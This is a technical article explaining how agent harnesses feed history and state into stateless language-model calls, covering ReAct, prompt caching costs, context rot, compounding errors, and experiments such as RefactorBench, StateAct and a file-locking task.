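# Stateless language-model calls in stateful agents: how each prompt carries the state and history of the work

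## What a stateless model call is, and what an agent needs from it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of one, and companies that sell access to models measure and bill usage in tokens. Other software uses a model by sending it a request and waiting for the reply. A call is one request and its reply, and the prompt is everything the model receives in that call, including instructions. Engineers also use "context" to mean the prompt.

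Since about 2022, programmers have written programs that call a language model repeatedly and act on its output by running commands, searching the web or editing files. The model, the program and its tools together form an agent. An agent works through a task in steps, and nearly every step depends on the ones before it. But the model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to put whatever matters about the past into each new prompt. A good deal of the work of engineering agents is deciding what to include.

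### The stateless call

A call is stateless when its output depends only on the model's fixed weights (the numbers that training produced), the text sent, and the random sampling that picks each token. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes the model as a function from a prompt to an answer, f(p) → a. Using the function does not change the weights, and it has no variable that could store a history. If a second request needs something from the first, the sender has to include it in the new prompt.

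The word "stateless" comes from computer networking. HTTP, the protocol of the web, is stateless too, and a site recognises a returning visitor only because the browser sends an identifying cookie with each request.

Two requests from OpenAI's documentation show the effect of statelessness. The first is "Tell me a joke" and the second is "Explain why this is funny." If an application sends the second request alone, the prompt contains no joke for "this" to refer to. The model may ask which joke the user means or invent one, but it can't explain the joke it just told, except by luck. If the application puts the first request and the joke before the second request, the same model can easily explain the joke because the prompt now contains it.

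Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, gives a similar pair of requests with their token counts. The greeting "Hello, Claude" comes to 12 input tokens. The follow-up, which asks for a description of language models, comes to 30 because it also carries the greeting and the model's reply. According to the guide, a developer can write the earlier replies by hand and send them as the model's own. This works because the model has no record of its own to compare them with.

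The context window limits how much a sender can put in front of a new question. OpenAI defines it as the largest number of tokens a single request can use, counting input, output and reasoning tokens. One 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a window of 128,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list a window of 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026. An agent that runs for long enough can fill even a window of that size.

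### The agent loop

The program around the model is the harness. It assembles each prompt, runs the tools and stores the records. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and its cycle is the common one:

1. The harness assembles a prompt.
2. It sends the prompt to the model.
3. If the model's output asks for a tool, such as a command to run on the user's machine, the harness runs it.
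4. The harness records the request and the result.
5. It goes back to the first step, and stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request.

In Bolin's example a user asks for an architecture diagram in a README file, the page that introduces a software project. The first prompt holds standing instructions, definitions of the tools, a note on which folders Codex may write to, the current working directory, and at the end the user's request. The model answers with some reasoning and a request for a command that prints the file. It cannot run the command itself. Codex does that, and then builds a second prompt out of the entire first prompt, the reasoning, the command and the file's text. Only now does the model have the contents of the README to work with. Some calls later it produces a message that the diagram is in place, and control returns to the user.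 When the user complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, Codex sends the whole accumulated exchange once more with the complaint at the end. (The prompt therefore grows at every step, and so would the cost, if providers did not reuse their computation on repeated text.)

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, put this loop into notation. The history up to step t is hₜ, and a serialiser φ turns it into text. The model then produces an output y with probability q(y | φ(hₜ)), and a parser ψ extracts an action from y. The probability that the agent takes action a is therefore the probability that ψ(y) = a. If the parser finds no valid action, the harness falls back on a default or tries again. The serialiser and parser are ordinary code. Chattopadhayay and Halder regard many well-known techniques, including scratchpads and prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning,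 as variations on these two parts. The agent is still a map from histories to actions under any of these variations.

### What goes into the prompt

The serialiser need not copy out the history and stop there. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the prompt as the output of an assembly function, C = A(c₁, …, cₙ), whose length may not exceed the context window. Its components are instructions, outside knowledge, tool definitions, memory of earlier interactions, the present state of the user or the world, and the immediate request. For an agent in the middle of a task a slightly different division is more useful:

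pₜ = A(I, sₜ, hₜ, mₜ, kₜ, oₜ)

Suppose an agent keeps an office supplied with printer toner. It checks the stock every morning and orders 40 cartridges when fewer than 10 remain. At some point its prompt might contain the following.

| Part of the prompt | What it holds | For the toner agent |
|---|---|---|
| I, instructions | Standing rules and tool definitions | Order below ten cartridges; never place an order twice |
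| sₜ, system state | How things stand now | Order 812, for 40 cartridges, is open |
| hₜ, process history | What the agent has seen, done and decided so far | The usual supplier had none; the manager approved another |
| mₜ, retrieved memories | Items the harness selected from a store outside the prompt | A note from March: the second supplier does not deliver on Fridays |
| kₜ, plan record | The steps of the task, each with its status | Check stock: done. Order: done. Confirm delivery: open |
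| oₜ, newest observation | The result of the latest action | Stock count: 3 |

A harness can leave parts out or combine them. Codex gives the model a tool for updating a plan, and it states the working directory, which is a piece of system state, in a message near the start of the prompt. If the directory changes during a conversation, Codex leaves that message unchanged and adds a new one further down, so the system state becomes part of the history. The prompt then contains both directories, and the model has to treat the later one as current.

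The prompt should include only part of what the harness knows. *Agent Lightning* (2025), which describes a framework for training agents, distinguishes the snapshot of an agent's full state from the model's input, which is the part of the snapshot that the model can see or needs for its decision. The toner agent, for example, needs only one order from a supplier's database that may list thousands.

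### Why the newest observation is not enough

On Monday morning the toner stock is 3, so the agent orders 40 cartridges, and the supplier promises delivery on Thursday. On Tuesday the stock is still 3. If the harness sends only the instructions and the newest observation, Tuesday's prompt matches Monday's word for word, and a stateless call has no basis for answering differently. The agent orders another 40, and on Wednesday it does so again. Each prompt contains the rule against ordering twice but no record of any earlier order.

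One line of system state, "order 812 is open", would prevent this. So would the process history, since it contains Monday's order. Even a complete history doesn't always show the current state, though, so the two are interchangeable only in simple cases. Suppose the supplier's website stopped responding just after the agent submitted the order. The history would contain one attempt and no confirmation, whether or not the order went through. The agent would have to check the supplier's list of orders to find out.

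Different histories can also lead to the same system state. If order 812 is open, the agent may have bought from the usual supplier, or that supplier may have run out and the manager agreed to a more expensive one. The agent doesn't need to know which happened to decide whether to order again, but it needs the history if someone in accounts asks why the bill went up.

Decision theory's standard model for situations like this is the partially observable Markov decision process. Each action changes the state of the world, possibly with some randomness, and the agent then receives an observation that depends on the new state but may not reveal it. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the world reached that state. The agent's difficulty is that it never sees this state directly.

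*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot that has to find its way around an office building. Its movements sometimes go wrong, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. If the robot chooses its action from the latest observation alone, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Some randomness in its choices helps a little, because a fixed rule can trap it in a loop. To do really well, it needs to remember its past actions and observations.

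They work through a small numerical example. Four squares lie in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three are blank and look identical. A robot's move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a wall at each end stops it from leaving the row. The robot starts on one of the three blank squares, each equally likely. It moves east and sees a blank square, so the probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares are now 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It moves east again and sees another blank square, and the probabilities become 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. Because the blank squares look identical, only the history gives the robot good reason to think that it started on the fourth square, that the wall blocked both moves, and that it should now go west.

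The list of probabilities is a belief state. Kaelbling and colleagues call it a sufficient statistic for the history, which means that once the robot has computed it correctly, the old moves and sightings add no information about where the robot is. The robot could then discard the history and keep only the four probabilities.

Most agents built on language models carry the history itself instead of computing anything of the kind. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent's policy as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history of observations, actions and rewards. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the context as, in effect, the agent's state. Keeping all of it is sufficient "by construction", because nothing has been deliberately discarded.

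That is a fairly modest claim about information. A full history holds everything the agent has received, but not what it never received, such as what happened to an order after the website stopped responding. The model may also fail to use a fact correctly even when it is in the prompt. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that the model has to recover the situation from raw text on every call. Two histories that justify exactly the same belief may differ in order, length or formatting, and the model may act differently because of those differences alone. Once the history outgrows the context window, the harness must shorten it, and the claim about information no longer holds.

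### Interfaces that store the conversation

The word "stateful" causes some confusion because providers apply it to interfaces built on stateless models. OpenAI's documentation describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", but the same page recommends the company's Responses API, an interface for sending such requests, because it is stateful. Both descriptions are right because the first is about the model and the second is about the interface.

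A developer who uses this interface does not have to resend the earlier messages. One option is to create a conversation object, which has a permanent identifier and collects messages, tool calls and tool results as they come in. Another is to attach the identifier of the previous response to the new request. In the joke example, the developer then sends only "Explain why this is funny." and an identifier. The server looks up the stored exchange and supplies it as input, so the model can explain the right joke without retaining anything from the earlier call. OpenAI charges for all the earlier input tokens in such a chain each time, although the developer sent them only once. Those tokens also take up room in the context window.

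With server-side storage, the provider keeps the record instead of the developer, but the model still receives it as input. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, and exempts the contents of conversation objects from that limit. Anthropic introduced a similar feature, message threads, in beta on November 2, 2026. The server keeps the conversation and the developer sends only what is new, which makes requests smaller and lets replies start sooner. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, so it is useful for an agent that calls the model frequently but not as long-term memory.

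Some developers prefer to keep the record themselves. Codex, for example, sends the history with every request, including the model's reasoning from earlier calls in encrypted form. Bolin explains that Codex does not use the identifier of the previous response, mainly so that every request remains fully stateless and so that customers who do not allow OpenAI to retain their data can use the product.

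### Statelessness and the identity of an agent

If the past reaches the model only as text that a program chose to include, it may be unclear whether there is a single agent at all. *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) argues that this is a real problem. It sets four conditions for counting as an agent: an observer must be able to tell the system apart from its surroundings, it must remain the same agent during a session, it must remain the same agent from one session to another, and its descriptions and actions must not contradict each other. Humans meet these conditions through having a body and a unified mind, and corporations through stable legal practices.

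Perrier and Bennett identify four features of language models that cause problems for agents. The models are stateless, their output is partly random, small changes in wording can greatly change their behavior, and they interact with the world only through text. The simplest agent they consider is a model that a program calls repeatedly with no history, so nothing connects one answer to the next. Adding the history to the prompt makes the agent more coherent, but the coherence then depends on how somebody selected and arranged the text. In their view, adding an external memory does not change this, since the model itself never updates and "Memory is just another form of context". It also raises new questions, such as whether two agents that share a model and have partly overlapping memory stores are two agents or one.

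Each model call is stateless, but that is a weak reason to conclude that the agent is stateless too. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), an essay on responsibility for the advice that chatbots give, accepts that each call is independent but denies that the deployed system therefore lacks a memory or a history. A provider who wants a stable persona has to store it outside the model, in databases and logs. The essay concludes that the people who build and run those layers are also responsible, and that one cannot assign responsibility to "the model itself". Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, whose jobs include managing state.

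Perrier and Bennett's own comparisons support this reply. They count conventional software agents as stateful because a machine has a definite configuration at any moment, but a harness with its stored records has one too. An ordinary computer has memory even though the circuit that adds two numbers retains nothing afterwards. Their treatment of corporations is an even greater problem for their position. If legal practice and records let a corporation persist after any employee leaves, it is hard to see why stored records could not let an agent persist from one call to the next.

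Perrier and Bennett reply that scaffolding (their word for memory, tools and the rest) mitigates the trouble without curing it. Even with "order 812 is open" in its prompt, the toner agent might order again because of an unlucky sample or an odd phrasing, but statelessness would not be the cause. A stateless function with no randomness would return the same answer every time it was given the same complete record, whereas a model with a built-in memory and noisy output could still contradict itself. The other features on their list cause most of the trouble. Statelessness makes the model depend on the record, so if the harness leaves out the open order, the model has no other source for that information. A harness can also act on its own records, for instance by refusing a duplicate order whatever the model outputs, and an argument about the model alone doesn't account for that.

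Definitions differ on where an agent ends. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) divides an agent's policy between the model and the scaffold, which handles prompting and memory, and treats the tools as part of the environment. Many engineers would count the tools as part of the agent. For most practical purposes, either convention works if people use it consistently. Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that how much these distinctions matter is largely an empirical question. They propose that developers measure, before and during deployment, how well a particular arrangement of model, memory and tools preserves an agent's properties over time.

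## ReAct: sending the whole history with every call

The simplest way to give a stateless model its past is to keep a word-for-word transcript of what the agent has seen, written and done, and to send all of it with every call. The toner agent would then have Monday's order in its prompt on Tuesday, because nothing ever leaves the prompt. This design is usually called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", after the version Yao, Zhao and colleagues described in *ReAct* (2022).

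### Thought, action, observation

Yao and colleagues start from an agent whose context at step t is cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which lists every observation and action so far in order. They then let the model also produce thoughts, which are free text with no effect on the outside world. Each thought âₜ joins the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), and later calls can use it. The model might use a thought to split the goal into parts, note that one part is finished, or work out where to look for something.

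Suppose the agent controls a robot in a text-based household game and has to put a clean tomato in the fridge. Its first three calls could look like this.

| Call | The whole prompt | The model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions. Task: put a clean tomato in the fridge. The kitchen has two countertops, a sink and a fridge. | Thought: tomatoes are often on countertops. Action: go to countertop 1. |
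| 2 | Instructions. Task: put a clean tomato in the fridge. The kitchen has two countertops, a sink and a fridge. Thought: tomatoes are often on countertops. Action: go to countertop 1. Observation: a knife and a mug. | Action: go to countertop 2. |
| 3 | Instructions. Task: put a clean tomato in the fridge. The kitchen has two countertops, a sink and a fridge. Thought: tomatoes are often on countertops. Action: go to countertop 1. Observation: a knife and a mug. Action: go to countertop 2. Observation: a tomato. | Thought: I have found the tomato and must wash it before it goes in the fridge. Action: take the tomato. |

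The transcript is the agent's only record of the state, and the harness adds to the end of it without editing the earlier text. The prompt never states that the robot is at countertop 2 or that countertop 1 holds no tomato, so the model has to work out both from the sequence of events.

### The first results

Yao and colleagues used Google's PaLM-540B without training it further. Each prompt began with one or more examples of solved tasks, in which people had written down their thoughts alongside their actions. To create an agent that only acted, for comparison, the researchers deleted the thoughts from the same examples.

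They ran both agents on ALFWorld, the household game in the example above, where a task can involve more than 50 locations and take more than 50 steps. On 134 test games, ReAct succeeded in 71% with the best of six prompts, against 45% for the best acting-only prompt. BUTLER, an older agent that learned by imitating 100,000 expert runs for each type of task, succeeded in 37%. ReAct's average over the six prompts was 57%, and even its worst prompt (48%) beat the best acting-only one. On WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description, ReAct succeeded in 40.0% of tasks, the acting-only agent in 30.1%, and human experts in 59.6%.

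Both agents had the complete history of actions and observations, so these results measure how much adding thoughts helps, not how much the history itself does. They do show that a complete history can be of little use to a model. In one ALFWorld game, the acting-only agent kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink, although its prompt already showed that the sink didn't contain one. When ReAct failed on questions that required looking things up in Wikipedia, it also often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

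The reason for ReAct's advantage is also disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance on ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the test task, and finds that small changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, can lower it. If that is right, the 2022 results are weak evidence that writing thoughts between actions helps, but the agent would still need the transcript.

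### What present agents keep

Handwritten examples matter less now that companies train models to reason before they act, but Codex and other agents still use the loop and the growing transcript. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), agents on long tasks accumulate thoughts, tool calls and observations in a single context, and one coding session routinely runs to millions of tokens and well over a hundred turns.

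Providers differ in how they treat old thoughts. By default, Anthropic's recent models receive their earlier reasoning again on every call. With some of its older models, the interface removes all earlier reasoning as soon as the user sends an ordinary message, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompt caching*. The actions and observations then stay in the transcript, but the reasons for the actions are lost unless the model also stated them in its visible output.

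### The cost of rereading

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) points out that when the model itself decides what to do next, each prompt grows in proportion to the number of steps. The total amount of text the model processes grows much faster.

Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000 tokens of thoughts, actions and observations. Call k then has a prompt of 2,000 + 1,000(k − 1) tokens. Adding up the prompts of N calls gives

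2,000N + 1,000 × N(N − 1)/2.

The model processes 1.325 million prompt tokens over 50 calls and 5.15 million over 100. Doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the total because the second term grows with the square of N. The 50th prompt contains only 51,000 tokens, so over the 50 calls the model processes each of them about 26 times on average.

### Prompt caching

Providers avoid most of this repeated work through prompt caching, which stores the results of processing a prompt and reuses them. As a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate values for each token, called key-value states, which it uses to refer back to that token later. OpenAI saves these values, not the text, for the beginning of a prompt. When a later request starts with exactly the same tokens, the server loads the saved values and the model processes only the rest.

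The match has to start at the first token because the values for each token depend on all the tokens before it. If a harness puts the current time at the top of its instructions, a new time makes the stored values for all later tokens unusable, even if the rest of the prompt is the same. A change at the end doesn't affect the values for earlier tokens. ReAct transcripts therefore suit caching very well, since each prompt is the previous one with text added at the end.

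OpenAI therefore advises developers to put stable material first and to append new messages instead of rewriting old ones, as Codex does when the working directory changes. Developers have good reason to put constantly changing system state near the end of the prompt. Shortening the history by summarising it or deleting old tool results also changes the text near the beginning, so the provider has to reprocess everything after the change.

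Caching greatly reduces the input cost. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million ordinary input tokens, $10 per million tokens written to the cache and $0.20 per million read from it. In the 50-call example, the harness pays to write each of the 51,000 distinct tokens once and to read 1.274 million tokens from the cache. The table gives the input cost for runs of three lengths.

| Calls | Last prompt, tokens | Total input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
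|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51,000 | 1.325 million | $10.60 | $0.76 |
| 100 | 101,000 | 5.15 million | $41.20 | $2.02 |
| 500 | 501,000 | 125.75 million | $1,006.00 | $30.06 |

These sums assume that the cache never expires. Anthropic keeps an entry for five minutes by default and renews it at no charge whenever a request uses it. The five minutes start when a request begins, so a slow reply or a slow tool uses up part of them. If the agent waits ten minutes for software tests before its 50th call, the harness has to write all 51,000 tokens to the cache again, which costs another 51 cents. Developers can pay more for a one-hour lifetime. OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes on its newer models. Writing to the cache on those models costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and reading from it costs a tenth or a twentieth of the ordinary price, depending on the model.

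Caching changes the price and waiting time of a call but not its prompt. The model still receives the whole transcript as input, the cached tokens still take up room in the context window, and each new token still depends on all the tokens before it. Caching therefore doesn't affect any loss of accuracy caused by a long prompt.

### Accuracy in long prompts

A model's performance declines as its prompt grows, which engineers call "context rot". Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes it as a gradual loss of precision and gives two reasons. First, a model relates every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens, and it tracks these relationships less well as their number grows. Second, models are trained less on long texts, because short ones are more common in their training data.

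The effect of length is hard to measure by itself because longer tasks are usually harder too. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI applications, kept the task the same and varied the length for 18 models. In one test, the models answered 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. One version of the prompt contained the entire chat history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and the other only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history didn't give the dates.

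Chroma also found that text resembling the answer was especially harmful to accuracy. When the answer was a classmate's best writing tip, adding a similar sentence about a professor's tip lowered accuracy, and lowered it more as the prompt got longer. A transcript tends to contain many such near matches. For example, a coding agent that has opened a file five times has up to five versions of it in its prompt, only one of which is current.

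Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier and were answering single questions. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied newer models running as ReAct agents. Four large open models searched the web or a fixed collection of documents for answers to difficult questions, with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and a limit of 100 turns. Accuracy dropped sharply as the transcripts grew. In short runs, the typical failure was a wrong answer stated confidently. In long runs, the models mostly either reported that they couldn't find the answer or gave a wrong one marked as uncertain.

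The models often gave up or guessed well before they filled the context window. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that demand long web searches, 58.2% of the runs by one model, GLM-4.7, ended this way, and none ended because the model had reached the window or turn limit. Hard questions could cause both long searches and failures, so Xia and colleagues looked separately at questions that a model answered correctly in at least 80% of its attempts. Giving up or guessing was still common when a model failed on these.

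They also used another model to label whether each step of a search made progress. Transcripts with more fruitless steps were more likely to end with the agent giving up or guessing than others of similar length, and longer transcripts were more likely to end that way than shorter ones with a similar share of fruitless steps. Telling GLM-4.7 to keep searching barely helped, as its rate of giving up or guessing on BrowseComp fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%. Average accuracy rose with all seven methods they tried for shortening or dividing up the history, but the agents also made more tool calls.

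Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, attributing the decline in success to the number of steps rather than the length of the prompt. Nine models carried out sequences of simple operations, such as updating several account balances, under three conditions. In one, the operations arrived one at a time and the full history stayed in the prompt. In another, the harness kept only recent history and a state carried forward from earlier turns. In the last, all the operations arrived together in one prompt. The models did best with the full history at every length. Each time the number of steps doubled, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 with the full history and by 0.69 with the shortened one.

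This is useful evidence against cutting the history carelessly, but it doesn't show that length is harmless. The shortened prompts lacked some of the model's own earlier work, so they differed in content as well as length. The models were also mostly small or old, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. (Mittal's projections for well-known benchmarks are best ignored. They rest on a success rate of 0.61 per step, which by the stated formula gives about 2% over eight steps, while the paper has 42%.)

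The two sets of results are compatible. Chroma's short prompts came from labelled data and contained everything needed to answer the question, whereas Mittal's left out things the model could have used. A shorter prompt probably helps if it still contains the right material. An agent in the middle of a task has no labels identifying that material, which is the main argument for keeping everything.

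### Errors that breed errors

Even a small error rate ruins a long task if nobody corrects the errors. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then t steps all succeed with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length H at which the chance of a flawless run falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

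An agent has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps with p = 0.99, and about 693 with p = 0.999. Small gains in reliability therefore let an agent complete much longer tasks, as long as p stays constant from step to step.

Sinha and colleagues found that models can become less accurate over a long task even when every step is simple. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On each turn, the prompt named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group they tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns, and its accuracy on individual turns kept falling.

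The cause might be the growing prompt or the model's own mistakes, which stay in the transcript. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy over 100 turns. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, even for the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its text, and after a string of mistakes another mistake is a likely continuation.

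Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for a correct result more than a likely continuation. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models approached each turn afresh, without referring back to previous answers in their reasoning. Deleting earlier history also helped the other models, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

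Most current agents use reasoning models, so this experiment gives some grounds for optimism. But a model that is adding numbers can ignore its old answers and recompute the total from the words and the dictionary, while a coding agent has to work with its earlier edits because later ones build on them. The models that Xia and colleagues studied also reasoned at every step, and they were still more likely to give up when their transcripts contained many failed attempts. This correlation may have other causes, but it suggests that a history of failures can still affect agents that reason.

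### RefactorBench: adding a record of the edits

If a model has trouble working out the present state from a long history, the harness can put that state directly in the prompt. *RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 refactoring tasks in nine popular Python projects. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, for instance by renaming a function and then correcting every file that uses it. Automatic tests check the structure of the resulting code. The reference solutions change about four files on average and as many as 31, so an agent that forgets which files it has changed is likely to leave the job half done.

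The main agent was SWE-agent, an open-source coding harness, with OpenAI's GPT-4. It solved 12% of the tasks with vague instructions, 22% with standard ones (18% in the paper's running text) and 27% with detailed ones. A human developer with five minutes per task solved 87% with the standard instructions. The agent never completed a task that required changes to more than six files. When the researchers combined three tasks it had solved separately into one, it failed every time.

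Some of the failures came from the transcript. A rejected edit typically added about 1,466 tokens to the prompt: two blocks of code, the error messages and some advice on fixing them. After several rejections, the agent sometimes got the edit accepted and then stopped, as though the edit had been the whole task.

Gautam and colleagues then changed the harness to give the model an up-to-date summary of all its edits before every call. The number of solved tasks rose by 43.9% in relative terms, averaged over the three kinds of instructions, and the number of completed subtasks rose by 71%. To save space, SWE-agent included only the last five observations in the prompt, while an average run took about 58 actions. The summary therefore gave the model information that had dropped out of its prompt, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the same summary would add to a full transcript.

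A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to answering that. The researchers gave a model a list of preferences in 15 categories, followed by a series of changes, such as moving dogs to the dislikes, and asked for the final list. The prompt contained everything the model needed. Over 125 runs, errors grew roughly in line with the number of changes.

An explicit state can also supply facts that the agent's own history lacks. In one demonstration, someone else renamed a function that the agent had edited. The harness added this to the state summary, and the agent opened the file to look at the change.

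The scores are out of date. Gautam and colleagues already reported early signs that agents using reasoning models solve many more of the tasks.

### StateAct: letting the model write the state

In RefactorBench a program compiled the record of edits, whereas *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) has the model write the state itself and keeps the full transcript. At every step the model restates the goal, lists a few facts about the current situation, writes a thought and chooses an action. In the tomato game, after finding the tomato, the model would output the goal (put a clean tomato in the fridge), its location (countertop 2), its inventory (nothing) and the places it has visited, followed by the thought and the action. All this is added to the transcript, so the next prompt has a recent statement of the goal and state near its end.

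With GPT-3.5, StateAct solved 77% of the ALFWorld test games, compared with 64% for ReAct. It averaged 19.1 steps per game instead of 31.5, which roughly made up for its longer prompts, and the full set of games cost about $8 with either method. Across five open models, average success rose from 58% to 66% on ALFWorld, from 23% to 31% on a crafting game and from 26% to 28% on WebShop. These are single runs on 100 or 134 tasks, so the smallest of these differences could easily be due to chance.

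Despite the name, the description of the state contributed little to the gain on ALFWorld. Rozanov and Rei tested the parts separately on the same five models:

| Written before each action | ALFWorld | WebShop | Crafting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought (ReAct) | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| State and thought | 58% | 18% | 34% |
| Goal and thought | 65% | 18% | 30% |
| Goal, state and thought | 66% | 28% | 31% |

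On ALFWorld, the reminder of the goal accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The state helped more in the crafting game, and on WebShop either addition made results worse unless the other was also present. Yao and colleagues had tried a related idea in 2022, when they limited the thoughts to the state of the surroundings and what remained to be done. Their best prompt of that kind solved 53% of the ALFWorld games, compared with 71% for free-form thoughts. Restating the situation seems to work better alongside reasoning than in place of it.

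The model's descriptions of the state were also sometimes wrong. Rozanov and Rei wrote a program that tracked the robot's actual location and possessions, and the model's descriptions matched it 88% of the time. Under StateAct, a wrong entry stays in the transcript, and later calls may rely on it. A harness that logs each edit as it happens avoids these mistakes, but it records only the kinds of facts its programmers chose in advance.

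## A file-locking experiment: working out the current state from the history

RefactorBench and StateAct put a statement of the current state into the prompt. With a plain transcript, the model has to work out the state itself. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) uses a small task to test how well it does this. The prompt always contains enough information to determine the state exactly, so missing information can't explain the model's mistakes.

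The agent manages three log files (alpha.log, beta.log and gamma.log) and report.txt. Each file is in the /logs or /archive folder and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file from /logs to /archive, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end. It gives one command per turn and has at most eight turns. The opening message shows which files are locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. A message then names the file but not its new state.

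### One episode, step by step

In one recorded episode, alpha.log starts unlocked and the other three files start locked. The last two columns of the table show the true state, which follows from the earlier messages. These columns are not part of the prompt.

| Step | Command | Result | beta.log | gamma.log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to /logs | Done | locked | locked |
| 2 | List the files | beta.log and gamma.log are here; a job toggled gamma.log | locked | unlocked |
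| 3 | Check gamma.log | Unlocked | locked | unlocked |
| 4 | Move gamma.log | Moved; a job toggled beta.log | unlocked | unlocked |
| 5 | Check beta.log | Unlocked | unlocked | unlocked |
| 6 | Move beta.log | Moved; a job toggled beta.log | locked | unlocked |
| 7 | Check beta.log | Locked | locked | unlocked |
| 8 | Finish | | locked | unlocked |

The agent succeeded, since alpha.log was already in the archive and nothing had changed report.txt. A reader can work out a lock's current state by hand from the last value the transcript gives for it and the number of toggles since then. The value has flipped if that number is odd and is otherwise unchanged. A short program that replays the history this way gets every lock right.

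Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, ran this episode with its reasoning mode off. It used three of its eight turns to check locks, and each check returned what the transcript already implied. Across all episodes, it averaged about three checks with reasoning off and about one and a half with it on.

### Writing reasoning and keeping it

Reasoning could help this agent in two ways. Writing it out gives the model extra computation just before it chooses a command, and keeping it in the prompt lets later calls reuse it instead of working out the state again. A ReAct agent does both, so its success rate can't show how much each contributes.

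Mouseli and Moayedi varied the two separately. They switched reasoning on or off without changing the model's weights. When reasoning was on, the harness kept either the whole of each earlier reply, including its reasoning, the visible reply without the reasoning, or only the command. All observations and executed commands stayed in the prompt in every condition.

The violation rate is the share of attempts to move or delete a file in /logs that targeted a locked file. An episode succeeded if the agent finished the task without touching a locked file or deleting anything. The researchers ran 500 episodes per condition with Qwen3-8B and 300 with the newer Qwen3.5-9B.

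| Reasoning before each command | Kept from earlier replies | Qwen3-8B violations | Qwen3-8B success | Qwen3.5-9B violations | Qwen3.5-9B success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Command | 22.8% | 44% | 15.2% | 35% |
| Yes | Command | 1.9% | 76% | 4.8% | 53% |
| Yes | Visible reply | 2.3% | 74% | 3.7% | 53% |
| Yes | Everything | 1.4% | 76% | 3.4% | 65% |

Writing reasoning accounts for most of the improvement. It lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, even though the harness deleted the reasoning after every turn. Keeping the reasoning lowered the rate by only another 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, writing reasoning lowered the rate by 10.4 points, and keeping it lowered the rate by another 1.4. Keeping the reasoning did help this model complete the task, and the model more often locked report.txt before the end.

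Keeping old reasoning helped more in longer episodes. With sixteen turns and seven toggles, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 28.5% without reasoning, 4.6% with reasoning that the harness then deleted, and 1.7% when the harness kept everything. Keeping only the visible replies didn't help (4.8%). The experiment didn't test which property of the longer episodes was responsible.

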